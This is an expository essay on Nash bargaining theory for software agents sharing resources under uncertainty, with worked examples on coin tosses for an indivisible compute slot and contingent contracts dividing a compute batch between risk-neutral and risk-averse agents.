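# Bargaining solutions for AI agents sharing resources under uncertain outcomes

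## The problem and its terms

A bargaining problem arises when two or more agents can gain by cooperating in more than one way and do not all prefer the same way. An employer and a union face one over wages, and two states face one over trade. The mathematical theory starts from these cases. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked how much each of two parties should expect to get from such a situation. Software agents meet the same problem when they share processor time, road space or network capacity. Baumann (2022) points out in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* that it is often unclear what "cooperating" means for learning agents (programs that adjust their behaviour to the rewards they receive), because there are many ways to share what cooperation produces.

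Uncertainty makes bargaining harder because the agents may have to agree on a division before they know how much there will be to divide or what a share will be worth. Sometimes the resource can't be split, and the obvious even-handed plan is to toss a coin for it. In these cases a bargaining rule has to rank uncertain prospects, and there is more than one defensible way to do that.

### Agreements, disagreement and efficiency

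A bargaining problem between two agents consists of a feasible set and a disagreement point. Each agreement the agents could carry out gives agent 1 a utility u₁ and agent 2 a utility u₂, where a utility is a number for how much the agent wants the result. The feasible set contains all the pairs (u₁, u₂) that these agreements produce. The disagreement point d = (d₁, d₂) is the pair the agents get if they reach no agreement. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, calls it the status quo. A bargaining rule, which economists usually call a solution, takes the feasible set and the disagreement point and picks one pair from the set. The definitions are the same for more than two agents, except that each pair becomes a list with one utility per agent.

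Bargaining rules of this kind measure each agent's gain relative to the disagreement point, so changing that point changes the gains. The disagreement point is often a modelling choice. *Formalizing Cooperation and Competition* (2026), which treats two travellers planning routes, sets the status quo at a cost of 8 for each and describes this as an illustrative baseline, without claiming that the travellers would end up there if talks failed.

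Most rules also require Pareto efficiency. An agreement is Pareto efficient if no other feasible agreement gives some agent more utility without giving another agent less. This requirement rules out waste but little else. When two agents share a resource they both want, every split that uses all of it is efficient, including one that gives everything to one agent. The rules differ in which efficient agreement they choose.

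Nash's model idealises the agents as highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. In the simple case he considers, neither agent can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent.

### What a utility number means

The theory uses the utilities that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* to describe choices under risk. Nash's example is a Mr Smith who knows that a coin toss tomorrow will decide whether he gets a Buick or a Cadillac. This prospect is a lottery, meaning a set of outcomes with a probability for each. Mr Smith can rank it against other prospects, such as getting the Buick for certain. Suppose an agent's rankings of lotteries are complete, consistent and continuous, and suppose that swapping one part of a lottery for something equally desirable never changes how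 the agent ranks the whole. Then the agent has a utility function u for which the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This average is the expected utility, written E[u].

One can measure an agent's utility for a guaranteed share of a processor's time by offering it a gamble instead. The gamble gives the agent either the whole processor, which has utility 1, or no time at all, which has utility 0. The utility of the time-share is the lowest chance of getting the whole processor at which the agent would accept the gamble. If that chance is 30 per cent, the time-share has utility 0.3.

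An agent's utilities therefore already reflect its attitude to risk. The essay *VNM expected utility theory* describes someone who will not give up $100 for a 10 per cent chance of $1,000. For this person, the utility of $100 exceeds a tenth of the utility of $1,000 plus nine tenths of the utility of nothing. A risk-neutral agent cares only about the average quantity it receives, so its utility rises in a straight line with quantity. For a risk-averse agent, each extra unit adds less utility than the one before, as when w units have a utility of √w.

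The unit and zero point of an agent's utility function are arbitrary. If u represents an agent's choices, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, because both functions rank all lotteries the same way. Setting the disagreement utility to zero, as Nash does, fixes the zero point but leaves each agent's unit free. Multiplying all of agent 1's utilities by a thousand, for example, would not change any of its choices. So two agents that each have utility 1 for the same processor slot do not necessarily want it equally. The agents' choices do not fix an exchange rate between their units, so a rule that adds up utilities needs a further principle to set one.

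De Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, warns that reducing a bargaining problem to utility pairs discards a lot of information. In one example, two risk-neutral people share up to four dollars, in whole dollars or by lottery. In another, they share four apples and four bananas, and one of them counts the pieces of fruit while the other wants the two kinds in equal numbers. With the utility functions he assigns, the two problems have the same feasible set, so a rule that depends only on utilities must pick the same utility pair in both. Equal treatment is easy to defend for the dollars, but it is much less obvious that the two people sharing fruit are in symmetrical positions. De Clippel keeps Nash's rule, rebuilding it from preferences over lotteries, but argues that the restriction to utility pairs is not self-evident.

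### An uncertain world and a deliberate coin toss

An agreement can involve chance because the world is uncertain or because the agents introduce the uncertainty themselves. *Sharing a Risky Cake* (Baqaee and Watt, 2010) studies an example of the first case, in which agents divide a resource of unknown size by writing a contract that specifies each agent's share for every possible size. *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2024) considers an example of the second, in which an arbitrator must give an indivisible item to one of two agents and could flip a coin to decide.

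Expected utility treats a coin toss and an uncertain harvest the same way, since both produce lotteries, but the two differ in ways that matter for bargaining. Agents can refuse the coin toss but not the uncertainty in the harvest. When two agents toss a coin for an indivisible item, one gets it exactly when the other does not. Natural uncertainty may also make one agent gain when the other loses, but it may instead raise or lower everyone's utility together, or affect each agent independently.

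Allowing agents to randomize deliberately between agreements changes the shape of the feasible set. Suppose one agreement gives the pair (a₁, a₂) and another gives (b₁, b₂). A lottery that selects the first with probability p gives agent 1 an expected utility of pa₁ + (1 − p)b₁ and agent 2 an expected utility of pa₂ + (1 − p)b₂. As p goes from 0 to 1, this pair moves along the straight line between the two original points. The two travellers in *Formalizing Cooperation and Competition* have four possible combinations of routes, with gains of (0, 0), (1, 1), (4, 3) and (3, 4). Without lotteries, they can gain equally only at (0, 0) or (1, 1), which are worse for both than either of the other two combinations. Lotteries let them reach every point of the triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 3) and (3, 4). For example, choosing between (4, 3) and (3, 4) with a fair coin gives each traveller an expected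 gain of 3.5.

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, and the convex hull of given points is the smallest convex set that contains them. Allowing every lottery turns a feasible set into its convex hull. Nash assumed a convex set for this reason, and he noted that a fair bargain might be an agreement to let chance decide which of the two gains. His assumption holds only if the agents are able and permitted to randomise, and Peitler treats the case where they are not as a separate kind of bargaining problem.

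### Before and after the uncertainty resolves

A plan can be judged ex ante, by the prospects it gives each agent before the uncertainty resolves, or ex post, by the outcome that results. Igarashi and Oh (2026), in *Fair Division of Lotteries*, show that the two judgments can differ widely. In their example, Tina, who fishes only for tuna, and Sam, who fishes only for salmon, are dividing three fishing grounds. Two of the grounds reliably yield 5 tons of each fish. The third is unexplored and, independently for each species, holds 1,000 tons with probability 0.01 and otherwise none.

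If Tina gets both known fishing grounds and Sam gets the unexplored one, each expects 10 tons of tuna, so ex ante neither would prefer the other's share. But Sam will almost certainly catch nothing and wish he had Tina's grounds, and the chance that neither envies the other after the catch is only 0.0099. If instead each gets one known ground and Sam also gets the unexplored one, Tina has reason to object ex ante, because Sam's grounds hold an expected 15 tons and hers hold 5. With probability 0.99, however, the unexplored ground has no tuna and neither envies the other.

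Efficiency also has an ex ante version, ex ante Pareto, which rules out a plan if another plan gives some agent more expected utility and no agent less. Because it compares expected utilities, it can rule out a plan even when every outcome of the alternative would leave some agent disappointed.

The same distinction separates the two ways of extending Nash's product of gains to an uncertain setting. The ex ante Nash rule chooses the plan that maximises

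∏ᵢ (E[uᵢ] − dᵢ)

where ∏ᵢ means multiplying over all the agents. One first averages each agent's utility over the possible outcomes, then subtracts what that agent would get from disagreement, and only then multiplies. Baqaee and Watt use this objective. So, in substance, does *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025), which applies the product to users' expected average rewards, measured from a benchmark in which every user is worst off.

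The ex post Nash rule chooses the plan that maximises

E[∏ᵢ (uᵢ − dᵢ)].

This rule multiplies the agents' gains within each possible outcome, then averages the products across outcomes. Despite the rule's name, the agents still choose their plan before the outcome is known. The rule evaluates how the agents fare together in each outcome, so an outcome in which at least one agent gains nothing adds zero to the average.

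The arbitrary units of utility don't affect how either formula ranks plans. Multiplying agent 1's utilities by ten, including its disagreement utility, multiplies each objective by ten for every plan. Both formulas need some care with losses, because two negative gains multiply to a positive number. The usual remedy is to consider only agreements in which no agent falls below the disagreement point.

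The two objectives can conflict when the agents' utilities are statistically dependent. Igarashi and Oh, who take disagreement to be worth zero, prove that if the utilities are independent, an allocation that maximises the product of expected utilities also maximises the expected product. In the fishing example, both calculations give the first allocation a score of 100.

Some work uses a variant that can change which option ranks highest. *Equitable Mechanism Design for Facility Location* (2025), which assesses procedures for siting a shared facility, takes the n-th root of the product for n agents before averaging over a procedure's random outcomes. Suppose there are two agents, and one option gives an even chance of a product of 1 or 0 while the other gives a certain product of 0.36. The gamble scores higher without the root (0.5 against 0.36), but the certain outcome scores higher with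 it (0.6 against 0.5). Taking the root after averaging would leave the original ranking unchanged.

### Two running examples

In the slot example, two agents both want one indivisible slot on a computing cluster. Whoever gets it has utility 1 and the other has 0. They could instead share the slot by taking turns, but switching between their jobs wastes time, so each gets only 0.3. If they fail to agree, both get 0. The pure outcomes worth considering are therefore (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.3, 0.3).

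If the agents cannot randomise, all three outcomes are Pareto efficient. If they can, the feasible set becomes the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the time-share lies inside it. A fair coin gives each agent an expected utility of 0.5, so the time-share is not ex ante Pareto efficient. But after the toss, one agent has the slot and the other has nothing, whereas the time-share guarantees both agents something.

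The batch example takes its chance from the world. Two agents will receive a batch of compute hours to share, and the batch is equally likely to be 36 hours or 100. Both know these odds. Agent 1 is risk-neutral, with utility w for w hours, and agent 2 is risk-averse, with utility √w. Disagreement again gives both 0. Before the size is known they must agree on a contract, which consists of two numbers: the hours a that agent 2 will get from a batch of 36, and the hours b that it will get from a batch of 100. Agent 1 takes the rest. Their expected utilities are

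E[u₁] = ½(36 − a) + ½(100 − b) = 68 − ½(a + b)

E[u₂] = ½√a + ½√b.

Agent 1 could get a utility of at most 68, by taking everything, and agent 2 at most 8. That gap reflects the units and isn't evidence that agent 1 has more at stake. Agent 2 is risk-averse, so it would be just as content with a guaranteed 64 hours as with the whole of the uncertain batch, which averages 68. Adding coin tosses to a contract doesn't help in this example, because if a contract gave agent 2 a random number of hours from a batch of known size, replacing that number with its average would leave agent 1 no worse off in expectation and agent 2 better off.

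Each rule examined below gives an answer for both examples. The slot example tests how a rule handles a deliberate gamble that one agent must lose, and the batch example tests how it divides a risk that neither agent chose.

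## Nash's rule: maximise the product of expected utilities

The ex ante form of Nash's rule maximises E[u₁] × E[u₂] when disagreement is worth zero to each of two agents. Nash argued for the rule by setting out conditions that a bargain between two rational and equally skilled people should satisfy, then proving that only this rule satisfies them all.

Nash's worked example is a barter between two people without money, Bill and Jack. Each values a bundle of goods at the sum of the values of its items. Jack's pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack. Under the rule, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill receives goods worth 20 to him and gives up goods worth 8, so he gains 12. Jack receives goods worth 9 to him and gives up goods worth 4, so he gains 5. The product of their gains is 60. If Bill also handed over his box, which is worth 4 to him and 1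 to Jack, the gains would be 8 and 6 and the product 48. If he instead kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4 and the product 56.

Bill's gain of 12 and Jack's gain of 5 do not show that Bill got the better deal, because the units of utility are arbitrary. Maximising the product avoids this problem by comparing proportional changes, which don't depend on units. Raising one agent's gain by a quarter justifies cutting the other's by up to a fifth, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. If Bill and Jack could also pay each other, and each valued money in proportion to its amount, the rule would give them equal profits in money.

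### The four axioms

The modern statement of the theory has four axioms. Nash listed three of them and built the fourth, scale invariance, into his definition of utility. The lecture notes *Bargaining* state all four explicitly.

Efficiency is the Pareto requirement. Nash needed only a weak version, which rules out an agreement if a feasible alternative is better for both agents. He included it because each agent wants as much utility as it can get.

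Scale invariance means that the rule selects the same agreement if the unit or zero point of an agent's utility function changes. Such a change does not affect the agent's preferences.

Symmetry requires the rule to give both agents equal utilities when swapping them leaves the feasible set unchanged and they have the same disagreement utility. Nash took this to express equal bargaining skill, which is a claim about what will happen between equals, while *Bargaining* treats it as a fairness property, which is a claim about what ought to happen. The proof works with either interpretation.

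Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that if the rule selects an agreement from a set, it must still select that agreement when some of the others become unavailable. Nash argued that if two agents would accept an agreement as a fair bargain from the larger set, they should be willing to promise each other not to pursue certain other agreements, since they weren't going to choose those anyway. The promise leaves them with a smaller set and the same bargain.

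This last axiom has drawn the most criticism. *Fair Bargains* accepts that it may be sensible for one individual's choices, but doubts that it is a compelling requirement of fair arbitration. The agreements that disappear might have been very good for one agent, and an arbitrator might think that losing them weakens that agent's claim. Nash's thought experiment doesn't fully answer this objection, because it assumes that the lost agreements played no part in making the original bargain fair. The thought experiment is more persuasive as an account of two rational bargainers who already know what they would settle for.

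In addition to using axioms, Nash described a second way to derive a solution in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950). He modelled the negotiation itself as a game in which each player acts independently.

### From the axioms to the product

The proof starts with any feasible set that is convex, closed and bounded, and in which both agents can gain. The disagreement point is (0, 0). For simplicity, we also assume that no agreement leaves either agent below zero.

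Some agreement in this set, with utilities (z₁, z₂), has the largest product u₁u₂. By scale invariance, dividing all of agent 1's utilities by z₁ and all of agent 2's by z₂ doesn't change which agreement the rule selects. This rescaling moves the agreement with the largest product to (1, 1), so no point in the rescaled set has a product above 1.

The next step is to show that no point in the rescaled set has utilities adding up to more than 2. Suppose there were such a point, (y₁, y₂), with y₁ + y₂ = 2 + ε for some positive ε. The agents could then agree on a lottery that gives (y₁, y₂) with probability p and (1, 1) otherwise. The product of their expected utilities would be

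(1 − p + py₁)(1 − p + py₂) = 1 + εp + p²(y₁y₂ − 1 − ε).

When p is very small, p² is much smaller than εp, so the product exceeds 1. That contradicts the fact that no point in the set has a product above 1.

The rescaled set therefore fits inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). (Nash drew a square with one side along the line u₁ + u₂ = 2, which also works when some agreements leave an agent worse off than disagreement.) If every point in the triangle were feasible, efficiency would require a point on the line u₁ + u₂ = 2 and symmetry would require u₁ = u₂, so the solution would be (1, 1).

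Finally, we remove the points of the triangle that were not in the original set. Since (1, 1) was in that set, independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the rule to still select it. Reversing the rescaling turns (1, 1) back into (z₁, z₂), the agreement with the largest product. The product rule itself satisfies the four axioms, so it is the only rule that does.

The step that limits the sum to 2 requires lotteries. In the slot example, if the agents can't toss a coin, the time-share has the largest product, at (0.3, 0.3). Rescaling moves the time-share to (1, 1), but it also moves the outcomes in which one agent gets the slot to about (3.3, 0) and (0, 3.3). These points lie well outside the triangle, so the argument fails at this step.

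Without lotteries, the axioms can contradict each other. For the two travellers described earlier, symmetry requires equal gains, but every pair of equal gains they can reach without a coin toss is inefficient. *On Iterated Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Qin, Tan and Wong, 2023) studies families of problems in which the feasible set need not be convex. For these families, the rules that satisfy the Nash axioms and always select a single point maximise a sequence of weighted products, using each later product to break ties left by the earlier ones.

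The proof also depends on lotteries to define the utility numbers. If one knew only how each agent ranked the outcomes, any numbers in the right order would represent that ranking equally well. De Clippel cites a 1969 result by Lloyd Shapley showing that no rule based only on utilities could then be efficient, give both agents more than they would get from disagreement, and select the same outcome regardless of which numbers were used.

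### A fair coin for the slot

If the agents in the slot example can use a lottery, they can give the slot to agent 1 with probability p and to agent 2 with probability 1 − p. Those probabilities are their expected utilities, so the lottery scores p(1 − p). The score is 0 if either agent is certain to get the slot, and it peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. The time-share scores only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Adding any chance of time-sharing to the fair coin toss lowers the score, because if the agents time-share with probability q and otherwise toss the coin, each expects 0.5 − 0.2q. Under Nash's rule, the agents therefore toss a fair coin for the slot.

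This answer doesn't depend on the contested axiom. The feasible set is already a symmetric triangle, so efficiency and symmetry are enough to give (0.5, 0.5). Anyone who prefers the time-share has to reject some other assumption, such as that the agents may randomise, that only expected utilities matter, or that a plan should be efficient in expected utility.

The agents' utilities already reflect their dislike of risk, so it is not a further objection. If switching between jobs wasted less time, or if the agents cared more about not ending up with nothing, the time-share might be worth 0.6 to each. Nash's rule would then choose it over the coin, because its product would be 0.36 and the coin's 0.25. The rule favours the time-share whenever it is worth more than 0.5 to each agent.

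Suppose the cluster's operator now forbids any plan that gives agent 2 an expected utility above 0.5. The fair coin is still available, so Nash's rule still selects it, by independence of irrelevant alternatives. Agent 2 now gets the maximum expected utility available to it, while agent 1 gets half of its own maximum. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule avoids this result.

In the batch example, maximising the same objective divides a resource of uncertain size, and the agents' different attitudes to risk affect the division.

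### Unequal bargaining power

Agents may have unequal claims or unequal strength. One of them might represent more users, or might have paid for more of the cluster. If one drops symmetry but still requires that both agents gain, the remaining axioms permit a family of weighted Nash rules. Each of these maximises

(E[u₁] − d₁)^α × (E[u₂] − d₂)^(1−α)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that represents agent 1's bargaining power. Setting α to one half gives the same choices as the unweighted rule. With more than two agents, each gain has its own exponent. A larger exponent is different from a larger unit of utility, because changing units still multiplies the score of every plan by the same amount.

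For the slot, the weighted score of a lottery is p^α(1 − p)^(1−α). This is highest when α/p = (1 − α)/(1 − p), which means p = α. An agent with a weight of two thirds therefore gets the slot with probability two thirds. At any weight, the time-share scores 0.3 and the best lottery scores at least 0.5, so unequal power changes the odds without making the time-share more attractive. One can also infer two agents' weights from the odds they would accept for an indivisible item, and those weights then determine what they should agree on in every other problem.

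Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, derive the whole family from independence of irrelevant alternatives and one other axiom. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2024), in *Bargaining via Weber's law*, do not assume independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under Weber's law, people notice a change in a stimulus, such as a weight or a light, only if the change exceeds a certain fraction of the stimulus. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan apply the law to gains in utility. Each agent proposes the highest utility for itself from which it could still make a gain it would notice without causing a loss the other agent would notice.

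If both agents' fractions are small, these proposals meet at a weighted Nash agreement that gives the more sensitive agent the larger weight. An agent that notices changes of 1 per cent has a weight of two thirds when bargaining with one that notices changes of 2 per cent. Equal fractions give the ordinary Nash rule. When the fractions are large, the result can differ from Nash's. This derivation replaces the disputed axiom with the empirical assumption that bargainers perceive utility as they perceive heaviness or brightness. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan do not test this assumption.

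### What a product of utilities means

A common complaint about Nash's rule is that the product of two people's utilities doesn't seem to measure anything, which makes the rule hard to recommend to people who want to understand it. Rubinstein, Safra and Thomson (1992) wrote that the rule "lacks a straightforward interpretation". Bastianello and LiCalzi (2019) quote them in *The Probability to Reach an Agreement as a Foundation for Axiomatic Bargaining* and add that economists often use the product to predict how bargaining will end, but hardly anyone uses it in real negotiations.

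A defender of the axioms can reply that the product needs no meaning of its own because it is only a way to compute the agreement the axioms require. This reply is logically sound but gives the bargainers little guidance. Several other answers are more informative, and each has its own assumptions.

Rubinstein, Safra and Thomson define the rule through the agents' preferences over risky threats. Suppose an agreement x* has been proposed, and one agent demands x instead, threatening to take steps that would make the talks break down with some probability. The threat is credible if the agent prefers demanding x at that risk to accepting x* for certain. The other agent has an answer if it finds insisting on x* at the same risk at least as good as conceding x. The Nash agreement is the one at which every credible demand has an answer.

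In the slot example, suppose the agents are about to toss a fair coin and agent 1 demands a 60 per cent chance instead. Agent 1 would accept a risk of breakdown of up to one sixth, because five sixths of 0.6 is 0.5. Agent 2 would accept a risk of up to one fifth to keep the fair coin, because four fifths of 0.5 is 0.4, its chance if it concedes. So agent 2 would refuse the demand at any risk agent 1 was willing to take. Now suppose the agents are about to use the 60–40 lottery and agent 2 demands a fair coin. Agent 2 would accept an 18 per cent risk of breakdown, since 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.41, which is more than 0.4. Agent 1 would rather concede than face that risk, since 0.82 × 0.6 = 0.492, which is less than 0.5. The 60–40 lottery therefore fails the test.

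Writing this condition in terms of utilities gives the product. Let p be the probability that the talks continue. Agent 1's demand is credible when p is greater than u₁(x*)/u₁(x), and agent 2 has an answer when p is at least u₂(x)/u₂(x*). Every credible demand has an answer if the second ratio is no larger than the first. Multiplying out the fractions gives u₁(x)u₂(x) ≤ u₁(x*)u₂(x*).

This reading assumes that agents can create a risk of breakdown and adjust its size, and that each knows how much risk the other will accept. It suits agents that negotiate with each other better than a central scheduler that imposes a plan, because nobody can threaten to walk away from the scheduler. De Clippel notes that the approach also covers some preferences that violate expected utility, but that its axioms include a strong form of symmetry that does not follow from equal bargaining ability.

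De Clippel's own version keeps Nash's axioms closer to their original form but applies them to physical outcomes and lotteries over them. His independence of irrelevant alternatives, for example, is about removing outcomes from the list of feasible ones. He also requires that the agents' preferences over infeasible outcomes not affect the agreement. Together with Nash's conditions and a technical requirement about agreements that both agents find equally good, this singles out Nash's rule. The utilities and their product are derived in the theorem, so there is no need to assume that they measure the strength of anyone's desires.

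De Clippel points out that, under the added requirement, an agent's attitude to risk can't affect the solution when the only outcomes are that one agent gets a good, the other does, or neither does. Each agent then prefers whatever gives it a higher chance of getting its good, however it feels about risk. In the slot example without the time-share, a timid agent and a bold one should therefore toss the same fair coin. Attitudes to risk matter again once there are intermediate outcomes. The argument assumes that both agents maximise expected utility and care only about what they themselves receive.

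Bastianello and LiCalzi interpret the product as a probability. A mediator wants to propose an agreement that both agents will accept, but doesn't know the least that each would settle for. She estimates that agent 1 will accept a given proposal with probability p₁ and agent 2 with probability p₂. If their decisions are statistically independent, both will accept with probability p₁p₂, so maximising the product gives her the best chance of agreement. The working-paper version (Bastianello and LiCalzi, 2018) describes how she might estimate these probabilities by comparing each proposal with a lottery between the agent's favourite outcome, which it would certainly accept, and the default outcome, which it would certainly refuse.

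This is probably the easiest interpretation to explain to the parties, but it changes what the numbers mean. The mediator's estimates must follow each agent's ranking of the proposals but don't have to match its attitude to risk. Suppose two risk-neutral people are dividing a cake worth 1 euro to the first and either 1 euro or 1,000 euros to the second. Nash's rule gives the same division in both cases, but the mediator might recommend different ones if she thinks the higher stakes affect what people will accept.

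The best proposal also depends on whether the agents' decisions are independent. For example, agents 1 and 2 might accept one proposal with probabilities 1 and 0.3, and another with probabilities 0.7 and 0.5. If their decisions are independent, both accept the second with probability 0.35, compared with 0.3 for the first, so the second is better. But if agent 2 tends to be demanding when agent 1 is easy to please, the probability that both accept the second could be only 0.2, making the first better. Bastianello and LiCalzi show that other assumptions about this dependence lead to different bargaining rules, including the egalitarian rule, which equalises gains, and the utilitarian rule, which maximises their sum.

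The timing of consent also matters in the slot example. If the mediator tosses a coin privately and then proposes that the winner take the slot, the loser will refuse, so the chance of agreement is zero. If she proposes the toss itself and each agent independently accepts with probability 0.5, the chance of agreement is 0.25, which is the score Nash's rule gives the fair coin. The reading therefore supports a coin toss only if the agents consent before the toss and cannot withdraw afterwards.

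Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of rational agents, gives an interpretation that needs neither threats nor a mediator. In it, you choose a plan without knowing which of the agents you will turn out to be. You score each plan by the geometric average of the agents' expected utilities, which is found by raising each one to the power of your chance of being that agent and multiplying the results. Unlike the ordinary weighted average, this doesn't require a common unit for everyone's utility. If you are equally likely to be either of two agents, the score is the square root of the product of their expected utilities. In the slot example, it is 0.5 for the fair coin and 0.3 for the time-share. Unequal chances give the weighted Nash rule.

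Garrabrant also points out that, in the rescaled units of Nash's proof, Nash's rule satisfies two rival ideals: it maximises both total utility and the utility of the worse-off agent. The selected agreement in these units is (1, 1), and no feasible pair has a larger sum, so no pair gives both agents more than 1. However, one must find the Nash agreement before choosing the units, so this is better as an explanation of the rule than as an independent argument for it.

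The geometric average still requires a disagreement point for each agent and some way to set the chances of being each agent. The method also uses an ordinary average for uncertainty about the world but a geometric one for uncertainty about who you are. Applying expected utility theory to both would mean using the ordinary average throughout, which requires a common unit for the agents' utilities. Garrabrant avoids this by rejecting the independence axiom, on which expected utility theory depends.

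## Sharing a resource whose amount is uncertain

The agents in the batch example need a contingent contract, one whose shares depend on how much of the resource arrives. The contract sets how much each agent gets on average and which agent bears the risk that little arrives. Nash's rule determines both together, because both affect the agents' expected utilities.

### The condition a contract must meet

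Take any contract and consider a small change to it. In one state, meaning one possible size of the resource, agent 1 hands agent 2 an extra ε units. If the state has probability p, agent 2's expected utility rises by pεu₂′, where u₂′ is its marginal utility in that state (the utility of one more unit). Agent 1's expected utility falls by pεu₁′. If the proportional gain and the proportional loss were unequal, a transfer in one direction or the other would raise Nash's product. At the maximum, therefore, pεu₂′/E[u₂] equals pεu₁′/E[u₁]. Cancelling pε and rearranging gives

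u₁′(w₁(s)) / u₂′(w₂(s)) = E[u₁] / E[u₂] for every state s,

where w₁(s) and w₂(s) are the two shares in state s and disagreement is worth zero. Baqaee and Watt prove that the condition holds whether the possible sizes form a short list or a continuous range.

The right-hand side is a single number, so the ratio of marginal utilities must be the same in every state. The probabilities affect the contract only through that number. If both agents have utility √w, for example, the ratio of marginal utilities depends only on the proportion each agent receives, so they split the resource in the same proportion whatever its amount. Since the agents are alike, each gets half.

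The constant ratio comes from efficiency alone. The economist Karl Borch showed in 1962 that every efficient way of sharing a risk between two parties maximises λ₁E[u₁] + λ₂E[u₂] for some positive weights λ₁ and λ₂. Maximising that sum requires u₁′/u₂′ = λ₂/λ₁ in every state. All bargaining rules that respect ex ante Pareto therefore choose contracts of Borch's kind, and they differ only in the weights. Nash's rule corresponds to λ₁ = E[u₂] and λ₂ = E[u₁], so each agent's weight is the other's expected utility. (Baqaee and Watt print these weights the other way round, which conflicts with their own condition.)

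### The batch example

In the batch example, agent 1's marginal utility is always 1, and agent 2's is 1/(2√w₂). The ratio is 2√w₂, which is constant only if agent 2 gets the same number of hours from either batch. Call that number c. The condition becomes

2√c = (68 − c)/√c,

so 2c = 68 − c and c = 22.67. Agent 2 gets 22.67 hours whatever happens. Agent 1 gets 13.33 hours from the small batch and 77.33 from the large one. Their expected utilities are 45.33 for agent 1 and 4.76 for agent 2.

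This is an insurance contract in which agent 1 insures agent 2 without lowering its own expected utility. If agent 2 instead took a third of whichever batch arrived, it would get 12 or 33.33 hours, which also average 22.67. Agent 1's expected utility would still be 45.33, but agent 2's would fall to 4.62. The agents would get those same shares if they waited to see the batch and then applied Nash's rule.

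The risk-averse agent can get a fixed amount from a risk-neutral partner only if the smallest batch is big enough to supply it, although Baqaee and Watt state that the agent always gets one. If the two batches held 10 and 126 hours, which also average 68, agent 2 would take all 10 hours of the small batch and 30.4 hours of the large one.

### Why risk aversion lowers an agent's share

Suppose agent 2's utility is w^r, where r = 1 means it is risk-neutral and a smaller r means it is more risk-averse. Maximising (68 − c)c^r gives c = 68r/(1 + r). Agent 2 therefore gets 34 hours on average if r = 1, 22.67 if r = ½, and 13.6 if r = ¼. Baqaee and Watt prove more generally that when one agent is risk-neutral, the other's expected share shrinks as it becomes more risk-averse.

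Agent 2's smaller share comes from how it values that share compared with getting nothing. The uncertainty of the batch plays no part, since agent 1 bears all of that risk, and agent 2 would still get 22.67 hours if the batch were certain to hold 68. An agent with utility w^r loses only about r per cent of its utility when it loses 1 per cent of its hours, so taking hours from a very risk-averse agent lowers Nash's product only slightly. In terms of the threats that Rubinstein, Safra and Thomson describe, such an agent gives way because it would rather accept fewer hours than risk a breakdown. Agents therefore have a motive to understate their risk aversion. This reasoning also does not justify the smaller share when a scheduler imposes the division.

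Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, show that the effect of risk aversion on bargaining terms depends on an agent's attitude to breakdown and other bad outcomes. Its attitude to gambles between good outcomes doesn't matter by itself. They prove that one bargainer can be more risk-averse than another about every gamble that excludes the very worst outcomes and still get better terms from every opponent.

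In the batch example, suppose agent 2 becomes risk-neutral about amounts up to 20 hours, with a marginal utility of 1. Above 20 hours its marginal utility is (20/w)^0.6, which makes it more cautious about gambles in that range than an agent with utility √w. Nash's rule now gives it a guaranteed 30.5 hours, up from 22.67. To predict how well a risk-averse agent will do, a designer therefore also needs to know which risks it dislikes.

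### When the opponent is risk-averse too

Baqaee and Watt conjecture that greater risk aversion lowers an agent's expected share against any opponent, but say they could not prove it. The following example refutes the conjecture. The batch holds 20 hours with probability 0.9 and 200 hours with probability 0.1, an average of 38, and agent 2 has utility √w. If agent 1 is risk-neutral, agent 2 gets a guaranteed 12.67 hours and agent 1 averages 25.33. If agent 1 is instead slightly risk-averse, with utility w^0.9, agent 2 gets 11.3 hours from the small batch and 20.7 from the large one, and agent 1's average rises to 25.75.

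Agent 1 gets more hours on average but values its uncertain share less than before, at the equivalent of 23.2 guaranteed hours. It now dislikes risk, and the extra hours only partly compensate for the risk it bears. Agent 1's new caution also lowers agent 2's expected utility from 3.56 to 3.48.

In *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Uncertainty*, Li, Sun and colleagues separate two effects that an agent's increased risk aversion can have on its opponent. They measure each agent's prospect by its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that the agent would value equally. For the family of utility functions they study, the two certainty equivalents add up to the same total under every efficient contract, so the agents are in effect dividing a fixed amount. When one agent becomes more risk-averse, it bargains less effectively, which helps its opponent. But the total may also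 shrink, because the same risk now reduces the agents' combined certainty equivalent by more, and that hurts the opponent. The harm can outweigh the benefit if the resource is very uncertain and the opponent is much more risk-averse than the agent. If the opponent is risk-neutral, the total doesn't shrink.

### When one agent has to bear the risk

Agents can't always write a contract for every size. Employees, for instance, often receive a fixed wage while the firm keeps whatever is left. Suppose the agents in the batch example can only agree on a fixed number of hours y for agent 1, and agent 2 gets the rest. Nash's rule then maximises

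y × ½(√(36 − y) + √(100 − y)),

which gives y = 32.2. Agent 2 gets 3.8 hours from the small batch or 67.8 from the large one. Although it now bears all the risk, its expected utility is 5.09, up from 4.76 under the insurance contract. Agent 1's falls from 45.33 to 32.2.

Agent 2 gains because a very small share would now be disastrous for it. When the batch is small, an extra hour is worth so much to agent 2 that Nash's rule sharply reduces what agent 1 receives. White, in *Prudence in Bargaining*, finds that risk-averse bargainers typically receive more when their payoff becomes risky, and that some are better off than they would be without the risk. She compares this to precautionary saving, in which people save more because their future income is uncertain. In her account, risk makes a bargainer behave as if it were more patient.

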